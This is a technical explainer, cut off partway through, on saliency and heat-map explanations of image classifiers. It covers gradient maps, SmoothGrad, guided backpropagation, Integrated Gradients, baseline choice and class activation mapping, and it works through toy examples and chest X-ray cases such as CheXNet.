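# Saliency and heat-map explanations of image classifiers: what they show and where they mislead

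## What is a heat-map explanation, and what question does it answer?

A saliency map, or heat map, is a coloured overlay that shows how much each part of an image mattered, by some measure, to the output of a neural network. A program computes a number for every pixel or region and displays the numbers as colours, often red for high values and blue for low ones. Researchers and software makers offer these overlays as explanations of image classifiers, the networks that assign an image to a class such as "husky" or "pneumonia".

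*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a typical case. It presents a 121-layer network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia and a heat map of the areas most indicative of it. In a caption for one example, a practising radiologist wrote that the model detects disease in the left lower and right upper lobes "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis".

The caption makes three claims: that disease lies where the colour is, that the coloured areas produced the high probability, and that the network got from those areas to that probability much as a doctor would. The overlay supports some of these claims much better than others. For one thing, the network was trained on labels that a program had extracted from radiology reports, and these labels recorded only that a disease was present somewhere in the image, not where it was.

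### From pixels to a class score

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. CheXNet's input is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 positions. A colour photograph of that size has three values at each position, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. A classifier is a function from this array to a short list of numbers, one for each class. Each of these numbers is called a class score, or logit, and can be any real number.

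The last step turns scores into probabilities. When an image belongs to exactly one of many classes, this step is usually the softmax, which gives class c the probability exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where S_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes k. When there is a single output, as in CheXNet's pneumonia detector, the step is a sigmoid, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−S)), which turns a score of 0 into a probability of one half.

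The distinction between a class's score and its probability matters for heat maps because the softmax probability of "dog" can rise when the score for "cat" falls, even if the score for "dog" stays the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed their maps from the raw class score. They gave this reason for using the score in a companion technique, which generates an artificial image with as high a score as possible. They also found that using probabilities in that technique produced less striking pictures.

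The gradient of the class score measures how fast the score changes when each input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. Back-propagation, the procedure also used in training, computes the gradient for all input values in one backward pass through the network. The gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in the given image, so it may not predict the effect of blacking out a whole region.

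Most networks in the heat-map literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting grid of activations is the filter's feature map. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network whose first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 and produces, after pooling neighbouring values, 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. The top convolutional layer produces 256 maps of only 6 by 6 cells, about one cell for every 37 pixels of the image's width. Many heat maps, including CheXNet's, start from such late feature maps, and a program enlarges the result to fit the image. The enlargement is part of the reason the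 colour appears in smooth blobs.

Researchers usually grade a medical classifier by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The version of CheXNet that covers 14 diseases reached 0.768 for pneumonia, so the X-ray with the pneumonia label ranks higher in about 77 of 100 such pairs. AUC depends only on how the outputs rank across a test set. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) points out that such metrics measure outcomes, not reasoning. In *Refining Tuberculosis Detection in CXR Imaging*, Güler, Günther and Anjos trained a tuberculosis classifier that had a test AUC of 1.00, but its heat maps sometimes marked the armpit.

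### Four questions behind one overlay

A viewer may take the same heat map to answer any of four questions: which pixels would change the score if altered slightly (sensitivity), which pixels account for the score (attribution), where the object or disease is (localisation), and why the network gave this output (reason). A computation on the network can fully answer the sensitivity question, and it can answer the attribution question once someone has chosen some conventions. Localisation requires information from outside the network, and the computation can only partly explain the reason for the output.

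To illustrate the differences, suppose a toy classifier takes two numbers, the brightness *a* of a patch of lung and the brightness *b* of a text label in the corner of the film, each running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its score for pneumonia is 3*a* + *b*. For an X-ray where *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.9, the score is 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.82.

The gradient is 3 for the lung patch and 1 for the label. A sensitivity map therefore colours the lung patch most strongly. This is correct, because a small change to the patch moves the score three times as much as the same change to the label.

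Attribution divides the score itself among the regions of the image. Compared with an all-black image, whose score is 0, the lung patch contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the label contributes 0.9, so the label now gets the strongest colour. Both maps correctly describe the same function at the same image, but they rank the two regions differently.

The all-black image in this calculation is the baseline, the reference with which an attribution method compares the input. An all-white baseline scores 4, which is 2.5 more than the X-ray, and the lung patch accounts for 2.4 of that difference and the label for 0.1. Changing the baseline has reversed the ranking, and nothing in the network determines which baseline to use. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel also depends on the values of others, so an attribution method needs another rule for dividing effects that pixels produce jointly. Some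 methods, such as Integrated Gradients, guarantee that the shares add up to the difference in output between image and baseline, but they still leave the choice of baseline open.

The formula 3*a* + *b* does not record where the disease is. A map can coincide with the diseased area, and often will if the network has learned the task well, but this has to be tested. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one "can expect" the pixels with large gradients to correspond to the object's location, and then tested the idea in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a program has to draw a box around the object. Because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, they combined their maps with a colour-based segmentation step. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their system, had location data to learn from. The maps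 therefore carry a good deal of information about location, considering that the network was trained only on class labels, but they are a poor substitute for a system built to find objects.

The reason for a prediction is the hardest thing to learn from a heat map. In the toy case, the label may matter because the hospital with the sickest patients stamped its films that way, but that fact is in the training data, and no heat map of this X-ray can reveal it. Highlighting a region also doesn't show which of its properties mattered. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, give the example of a bird, where the map marks the place but the network may have responded to a beak or just to a bright area. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that saliency maps rarely separate what drives a prediction from what merely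 accompanies it in the data, so clinicians may infer a mechanism where there is none.

CheXNet's overlay is closest to an attribution. It is made by multiplying each late feature map by its learned weight for pneumonia and adding the results, so the value in each cell of the coarse grid is that cell's share of the pneumonia score. In the caption, the radiologist also interprets the overlay as showing where the disease is and why the model predicted pneumonia.

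### Why husky, and why not shih-tzu?

Even a viewer who wants only an attribution has to specify what the class is being compared with. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible questions along two axes, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame can be pointwise, as in "Why husky?", which concerns the evidence for a single class, or contrastive, as in "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Granularity is whether the question concerns one class (husky) or a group of classes (dog). A question can combine the two, as in "Why a sports car and not other cars?"

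A map that answers one of these questions well can be useless for another. Fur texture helps to tell a husky from a shih-tzu, but it has little bearing on why the animal is a dog rather than a cat. The pointwise question "Why husky?" concerns only the score S_husky. The contrastive question "Why husky rather than shih-tzu?" concerns the difference S_husky − S_shih-tzu, which alone determines the ratio of the two softmax probabilities. Four legs and a tail may raise both scores equally, in which case they belong in the pointwise map but not in the contrastive one.

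Standard methods answer the pointwise question about a class, usually without an on-screen notice that they do. To get contrastive maps for a photograph of a sports car, Elisha and colleagues had to use modified versions of Grad-CAM, a popular method that makes a coarse map from late feature maps. The difference matters in medical practice because pneumonia often looks vague on an X-ray and overlaps with other diagnoses. A radiologist deciding between pneumonia and a partly collapsed lung wants to know what evidence favours one over the other. The 14-disease version of CheXNet computes each disease's map from that disease's own weights, so the two maps may well highlight the same patch without helping the radiologist decide.

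### Faithfulness and localisation

A heat map is faithful if it marks the regions the network actually uses. Researchers test this by altering the marked pixels and recording what happens to the output. A map does well on localisation if it marks the regions a human expert has outlined, which researchers can check by laying the map over the outline, without running the network again. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* draws nearly the same distinction between faithfulness and what it calls plausibility, meaning a map's agreement with clinical expectations.

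A faithful map can fail on localisation. This happens when the network relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no bearing on disease. If the shortcut is a hospital's text label, for example, a faithful map will mark the label instead of the lesion. This failure is useful because it exposes the shortcut. A map can also mark the lesion accurately while the network's output depends on something else. The review describes this case as more worrying, because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

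Published checks of heat maps often cover only localisation. For *PulmoX-Net*, a recent chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heat maps from correctly classified images. *PulmoX-Net* reports that 95% of the maps at least partly matched the region where one would expect the abnormality, and that the mean plausibility score was 4.39 out of 5. These are good figures for localisation, but the sample left out the network's mistakes. A method that highlighted any suspicious-looking patch of lung, regardless of how the network reached its classification, could score just as well.

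### Origins and present uses

In the study of vision, "saliency map" has an older meaning: a prediction of where people will look first in a picture. Researchers check these predictions against eye-tracker recordings, and engineers use them, for instance, to allocate more of a compressed video file's data to the parts viewers will look at. Such a map doesn't require a classifier, whereas an explanation map depends on a particular network and class and should change when either does. Nguyen and colleagues describe saliency maps as answering the question "Where does the model look?", which invites confusion between the two kinds of map, because a convolutional network has no gaze and processes every pixel it receives.

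Explanation maps for deep image classifiers date from two 2013 papers. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network identifies the object or just uses its surroundings. They slid a grey square over the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply. If a ball in the same picture was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". Simonyan and colleagues instead used the gradient of the class score, which takes a single backward pass, while the sliding square requires a new run of the network for every position. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classifiers in 2010. Most later methods build on one of these two ideas, either covering parts of the image or tracing the score back through the network.

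Saliency maps are now the most widely used kind of explanation in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. Tuberculosis screening is perhaps the clearest commercial case. The software analyzes a chest X-ray and returns a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, and a score above a set threshold can trigger a referral for further tests. The software also produces a second image with a heat map or boxes showing where the abnormalities are, as the Malaysian Ministry of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray* describes. Güler and colleagues report that commercial tuberculosis products typically include saliency maps.

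The World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends such software, based on low-certainty evidence, as a replacement for human readers in tuberculosis screening and triage of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation dates from 2021, and WHO announced its approval of six products in June 2025, as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) records. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that clinical practices already use saliency maps for quality assurance when software reads their chest X-rays. A screening programme that uses the heat map to find the abnormality depends on localisation, while a practice that uses it to check the software depends on faithfulness.

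## How is a map computed from the gradient?

The simplest explanation map, from Simonyan and colleagues, shows the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel. They started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Close to any one image, a linear function whose weights are the gradient approximates a deep network's score, even though the network is far from linear overall.

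A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic:

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.5·x2

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the usual activation function in these networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The score therefore rises by 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, and increasing x1 beyond 1 has no effect. The other input, x2, always adds half its value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the x1 part on its own to show a weakness of gradients. The image to explain is x = (2, 1), where each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 2 (brightest). Its score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and an all-black image scores 0.

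### From the score to the coloured picture

Someone first has to choose a class. Simonyan and colleagues chose the highest-scoring class, but every class has a gradient and therefore a map, however low its score. The program then runs the image forward through the network and stores which ReLUs received a positive input. In the example, the only ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0.

The backward pass starts at the score with a derivative of 1 and applies the chain rule layer by layer. At a convolutional layer, the program convolves the incoming derivatives with a flipped copy of the filter. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, the derivative goes back to the position of that value and the other positions get 0. A ReLU passes the derivative on unchanged if its input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise sets it to 0. The ReLU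 in the example had a negative input, so the derivative for x1 is 0. Only the weight 0.5 lies between x2 and the score, so the gradient is (0, 0.5).

For a colour photograph, this procedure produces three signed numbers per pixel, and each step in turning them into a picture discards information. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each number, so their map doesn't distinguish a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter from one that would lower it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that this loss can be harmless or even helpful. In photographs, the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, so the sign is a poor guide to whether a pixel is evidence for "ball". Taking absolute values gave them clearer pictures. In their handwritten digit data, where the digits are always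 white on black, a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. An X-ray is arguably more like the digits, because bright and dark have fixed physical meanings.

The next step reduces the three colour channels to one number per pixel by taking the largest absolute value. If the gradients at a pixel are 0.1 for red, −0.6 for green and 0.2 for blue, the map shows 0.6 but not that it came from green. This also exaggerates the effect of ordinary brightening, since raising all three channels equally changes the score at a rate of only 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues combine the channels before displaying their maps, and a program that adds the three values would show this pixel at half the strength. A grey-scale X-ray with one channel doesn't need this step.

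The program then stretches the numbers to fit the colour scale. Dividing by the largest value turns the example's (0, 0.5) into (0, 1), and a network whose score was a thousandth as large would yield the same picture. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial that trains a small pneumonia classifier on children's chest X-rays, warns that rescaling each map separately makes weak and strong explanations look equally intense. A strong red therefore means "high for this image", and colours can't be compared between two patients' maps. A few pixels also often have gradients far above the rest, and rescaling then pushes everything else to the dark end of the scale. To prevent this, Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, so the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in an image of 224 by 224, all get the same colour. They report that without the cap, a map may come out almost entirely black.

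The last choice is the colour scheme and the transparency of the overlay. Smilkov and colleagues write that the mapping from values to colours can greatly affect a viewer's impression. Part of the difference between two published maps may come from these settings.

### Score or probability

A program can start the backward pass at the class's probability instead of its raw score, and the result may be a different map. For a classifier with one output and a sigmoid, the chain rule gives

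∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) · ∂S/∂x_i

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map removes it. In the example, p is 0.818 and the factor shrinks the gradient from (0, 0.5) to about (0, 0.075), but the rescaled map looks the same. The factor can be tiny, as in the tutorial's pneumonia example, where p is 0.99999964 and p(1 − p) is about 0.00000035. If a computer rounds p to exactly 1, the whole map is 0.

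With several classes and a softmax, the two maps differ in shape as well. The gradient of the probability is then

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ p_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i)

where the sum runs over all classes k. The term after the minus sign is the average gradient of all the scores, weighted by probability. When husky and shih-tzu share nearly all the probability, a pixel that raises both scores equally almost vanishes from the map of the husky probability. Such a map therefore partly answers the contrastive question "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", whether or not the user meant to ask it. Publications don't agree on which to use. The tutorial starts from the score, while Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1.

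### Why the maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps are usually speckled, with bright dots clustered loosely around the object and many others scattered over the background. One explanation is that the network really does depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues concede that nobody can rule this out in advance, but they propose that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image, so its value at any one image is partly accidental.

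To support this, they took one image and added a faint random pattern in small steps. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the gradients at a single pixel fluctuated widely relative to the largest gradient in the image. This is expected of a network made of ReLUs, because its score consists of linear pieces joined at creases, and crossing a crease changes the gradient abruptly even though the score hardly changes.

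Depth makes the problem worse. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that in deep feedforward networks, the gradients at neighbouring inputs become indistinguishable from white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. In residual networks, which have extra connections that carry a layer's input around it, neighbouring gradients remain partly related even at 50 layers. The paper is about why deep networks are hard to train, but its result suggests that the amount of speckle depends on the network's architecture as well as on the picture.

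Training matters too. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that for a single-layer network S = H(w·x), the gradient can change between two nearby images by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · (distance between the images)

where H″ is the curvature of the activation function. Less curvature and smaller weights mean steadier maps. (A ReLU has a corner with no finite curvature, so the formula is a guide to deep ReLU networks and no guarantee.) They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause errors. On a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training concentrated the plain gradient on fewer pixels, raising an index of concentration from 0.49 to 0.68. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps also became slightly less stable by another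 measure, which compares changes in the map with changes in the scores. A cleaner map obtained this way explains a different and less accurate network, so it is no help to someone who wants to know about the original one.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

M(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x + ε_1, ..., x + ε_n

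Each ε is a new pattern of random noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked best, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. Using 50 copies requires 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. Simonyan and colleagues had already done something similar on a small scale, averaging each published map over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

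The evidence that SmoothGrad works is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, with the greatest benefit for objects on a uniform background. A map is coherent in this sense if its colour sits on the object, so the comparison concerns localisation, not faithfulness. They state that no ground truth exists for a quantitative test, and they leave open whether the sharpening has a different cause from the one they propose.

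Adding noise can also give a black pixel a negative value, which no real image contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such samples and puts their proportion as high as 12.62%. *When Explanations Lie* clips each noisy copy back to the permitted range, which keeps the images valid but makes the noise lopsided at black and white pixels. The tutorial also averages the absolute values of the gradients, whereas the formula above averages signed gradients, so two maps labelled SmoothGrad can differ. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the tutorial's average is 1.

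SmoothGrad makes almost no difference in the example. With a pixel range of 0 to 2, the recommended noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4. x1 affects the score only when the noise pushes it from 2 to below 1, which happens in at most about 0.6% of copies. The averaged gradient is therefore (0.006, 0.5) at best, and x1 stays practically invisible.

### Guided backpropagation

Some methods get a sharper picture by changing the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to show which patterns activate individual units deep inside a network without pooling layers. Deconvolution, an earlier technique by Zeiler and Fergus, gave no recognisable structure for these units. The ordinary gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ in how they treat a ReLU on the backward pass. The ordinary gradient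 passes the derivative through only if the ReLU's forward input was positive. Deconvolution passes it only if the derivative itself is positive, regardless of the forward input. Guided backpropagation passes it only if both are positive, and otherwise sets it to 0.

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures with a single backward pass, but it is hard to say what they measure. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient. In their technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say the method has a clear drawback, which is that it cannot identify negative influences on the output.

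The example shows that guided backpropagation can also lose positive gradients. In the darker image (0.5, 1), the ReLU's input, 1 − x1, is 0.5. Brightening x1 reduces the ReLU's output, which the score subtracts, so the gradient for x1 is 1. On the backward pass, the derivative that arrives at the ReLU is −1. The ordinary gradient method passes it on unchanged, and the minus sign in 1 − x1 turns it into +1. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with 0, so it gives no colour to an input that raises the score by reducing something the score subtracts.

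Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared on some images but tended to fail on others, especially those with a uniform background. It was also the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same picture, such as a cat and a dog, and it does badly in tests that replace the network's weights with random ones.

### Where the score has levelled off

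None of these methods solves the problem with x1. At the image (2, 1), the score is flat with respect to x1, so the gradient for x1 is 0, even though making x1 black would lower the score from 1.5 to 0.5. Researchers call this saturation. The 0 is correct as a measure of sensitivity but misleading as an attribution. If x1 were a patch of lung so white that a small change in brightness didn't affect the score, the map would leave it blank and colour x2.

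Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value looks like a remedy:

credit to x_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

Gradient times input takes one backward pass and a multiplication. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. In the example, x1 gets a credit of 2 × 0 = 0, because its gradient is 0, and x2 gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. These credits are the same as the gradients and add up to only a third of the score.

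Multiplying by the pixel values also mixes the photograph into the map. Smilkov and colleagues observe that this makes the maps look simpler and sharper, but that an edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Pixels with the value 0 always get 0 in the map. If 0 stands for black, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background never highlights the ball.

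*Not Just a Black Box* proposes a different remedy, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image, and so registers a difference even where the gradient is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different credits to two networks that compute the same function but are wired differently. They argue that the explanations should be identical because the networks behave identically on every image. The ordinary gradient meets this requirement, and they wanted a method that also met it but gave credit to an input like x1.

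### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients collects gradients along the way from a baseline image to the actual one. In the usual version, the program starts with a black image and fades the photograph in gradually, pixel by pixel in proportion, and computes the gradient at each stage. The formula for one input is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂S/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

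where x′ is the baseline and α is how far the fade has progressed. In words, it is the average gradient along the path times the distance the pixel has travelled.

For the example with baseline (0, 0), the images on the path are (2α, α). The gradient with respect to x1 is 1 in the first half of the fade, where x1 is below 1, and 0 in the second half, where x1 is above 1. The average is 0.5 and x1 changes by 2, so its credit is 1. The gradient with respect to x2 is 0.5 throughout and x2 changes by 1, so its credit is 0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (1, 0.5). This is twice as much credit for x1 as for x2, whereas the plain gradient gave x1 none.

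The credits add up to 1.5, which is exactly the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. This equality always holds for networks of the usual kinds. When α increases a little, the score changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the change in that pixel's value. Adding up these changes from start to finish gives both the total change in score and the total of the credits, so the two are equal. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It guarantees that if only one input differs from the baseline and the score changes as a result, that input gets credit for the change.

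A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over m steps, each of which requires a gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral in most of their applications, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Completeness provides a check, because the credits should add up to the known difference in scores. In the example, x1 is on the rising part at 9 of 20 evenly spaced steps, so its credit is 0.9 and the total is 1.4 instead of 1.5. With 100 steps the total is 1.48. The check catches calculation errors but doesn't test whether the credit is divided sensibly.

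The choice between score and probability matters more here because it changes the ratio between the attributions. If S goes through a sigmoid, the probability rises from 0.5 for the black image to 0.818, and Integrated Gradients divides that rise into about 0.222 for x1 and 0.096 for x2. The ratio is now about 2.3 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for the score. Rescaling no longer removes the difference, because the factor p(1 − p) changes along the path.

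The signs of the credits can add information. Sundararajan and colleagues computed credits for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and displayed positive values in green and negative ones in red. The credits were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the rim and negative in the middle. The researchers concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. Absolute values would not have shown this difference in sign between the rim and the middle.

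Completeness alone does not determine how the score is divided among the pixels. Wang and colleagues point out that an image has one score and as many unknown credits as pixels, so infinitely many divisions add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added other requirements, including that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal credit. They argued that the straight path is the only single path that always meets these requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later authors found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness again under four other sets of assumptions. The mathematics is now sounder, but a user still has to accept one of those sets.

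A small case from the 2017 paper shows how much the credits depend on the assumptions. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 3). During the fade x1 is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Another method, which economists developed for sharing costs, switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over the possible orders. It gives each input one half. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one over the other. The choice makes no difference in the worked example, because its score is the sum of an x1 part and an x2 part, and every path gives the same credits when inputs don't interact, but in a real network nearly all pixels interact.

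Integration also doesn't remove speckle. The half-faded images on a straight path may be unlike any in the training data, and their gradients can be large for irrelevant pixels. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses the path based on the network, fading in the least important pixels first. Its map for a photograph of a flower pot shows less noise outside the pot.

### What the baseline decides

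Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the network's output for the patient's X-ray and its output for a second image, called the baseline. In the example, the credits for the same network and the same image depend on the baseline as follows.

| Baseline | Score of baseline | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
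| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) removes all of x1's credit, because the formula multiplies the gradient term by the distance x_i − x′_i, which is 0 for any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline. With (1, 0), x1 does change between the baseline and the image, but only over the flat part of the score. All four rows are correct, but a finished heat map rarely shows the baseline used to compute it.

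With a black baseline, then, a black pixel can't receive any credit, and a nearly black one receives little unless its gradients are very large. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so when air has escaped into the space around a lung and the lung has collapsed, the evidence is a dark area where the fine markings of lung tissue should be. Suppose a network has learned this and its score is S = 1 − d, where d is the brightness of that area from 0 to 1. If the area is completely black, the score is 1, the highest possible. The black baseline also scores 1, so the area gets a credit of 0. With a white baseline, which scores 0, the same area gets a credit of 1.

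Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because they wanted a baseline that met two conditions. Its score should be near zero, so that the credits account for the image's own score, and it should contain no signal, so that the credits reflect features of the image alone. A black image meets both conditions for photographs of objects. They mention random noise as an alternative but prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly. The network S = 1 − d does not meet the first condition, since its black baseline has the highest possible score. A user who checked the baseline's score before making the map would notice the problem.

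A blank input is harder to define in medicine. The natural comparison for a diseased chest might be the same chest without the disease, but that image usually doesn't exist. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) look for baselines with a medical meaning.

An array of zeros is not always a black image, because programs often rescale images before feeding them to a network. *When Explanations Lie* uses values from −1 to 1, so black is −1 and an array of zeros, the tutorial's default baseline, is a mid-grey image. With that baseline, mid-grey pixels cannot receive credit. Gradient times input also gives them none on this scale.

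### Blurred, averaged and multiple baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several kinds of baseline for image classifiers and finds assumptions built into each. Instead of fading in from black, a method can start with a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* describes an earlier method of this type that reduces the artefacts caused by unnatural images along the path. Blurring removes detail but leaves broad areas much as they were. Edges and textures can therefore get credit whatever their brightness, but the middle of a large, even region hardly changes, so it gets little. On an X-ray, a blurred baseline would give a thin dark line credit that it misses with a black baseline, but would help less with a wide dark area.

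Another approach is to average the results from many baselines. A single constant colour usually biases the credits, according to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), and averaging makes it less likely that one baseline dominates. The paper describes random images clustered around the image itself as a common choice. But if the cluster is tight, the saturation problem returns, because baselines close to (2, 1) all lie on the flat part of the score and x1 again gets no credit.

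Expected gradients, the method of Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draws its baselines from the training images:

EG_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂S/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x′ is a random training image and α a random number between 0 and 1. The program draws both afresh for each sample, so it doesn't need to complete a whole path for every baseline. A black pixel now gets credit whenever the training images are brighter at that position, which answers the objection about dark regions. The credits add up to the image's score minus the average score of the training images. If the training set in the example consisted of (0, 0) and (2, 0) in equal numbers, the two inputs would get equal credit, (0.5, 0.5), which is halfway between the first and last rows of the table. The total would be 1.5 − 0.5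 = 1. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary image and more on which images are in the training set.

Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic, non-image data with correlated features, where it beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 measures, by small margins. On one typical measure, expected gradients scored 3.731, Integrated Gradients 3.667 and the plain gradient 0.096, so most of the gain over the plain gradient came from using a baseline at all. For images, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. This is plausible because the background of a photograph differs from that of most training images.

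The number of samples needed depends on what the maps are for. Erion and colleagues drew 100 samples per image for the maps they displayed, which is practical for a single picture. They also wanted to use the credits during training, to push a network towards smoother maps, and found that one sample per image was enough because the errors average out over many training steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured 1.12 seconds per training step with 32 samples on a 50-layer network, about 130 times as long as with its own faster method.

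In practice, the baseline sometimes matters less than the arithmetic suggests. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2026) compared three baselines for a network that detects tumours on microscope slides: samples from the opposite class, the average of the data, and zero. The average and zero scored lower, but the maps looked nearly the same. That network takes lists of features from a separate encoder, for which zero doesn't mean black, so the result is weak evidence about dark regions in an X-ray. The direct test for an X-ray is to recompute the map with a white baseline and see whether any dark area lights up.

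## How do Grad-CAM, occlusion and attention maps work?

Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients assign a number to every pixel. The smooth blobs of colour on most medical heat maps come from methods that instead assign numbers to the few dozen cells of a late feature map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses late convolutional layers because they respond to things like object parts and still record roughly where they are, while the fully connected layers that often follow lose the position.

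### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network reduces each feature map to a single number by averaging over all its positions, a step known as global average pooling. One layer of weights then combines these numbers into class scores. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, which differs from the average only by a constant factor:

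S_c = Σ_k w_k · Σ_xy f_k(x, y) = Σ_xy Σ_k w_k · f_k(x, y)

Here f_k(x, y) is the activation of feature map k at position (x, y), and w_k is that feature map's weight for class c. The two sides add up the same products in a different order, first one feature map at a time and then one position at a time. The total for a single position is the value of the heat map there:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · f_k(x, y)

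The cells of the map therefore add up to the class score. Some networks add a constant to the score, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero. The method also has a built-in baseline, which is a feature map with no activation, and it measures each cell's share against that.

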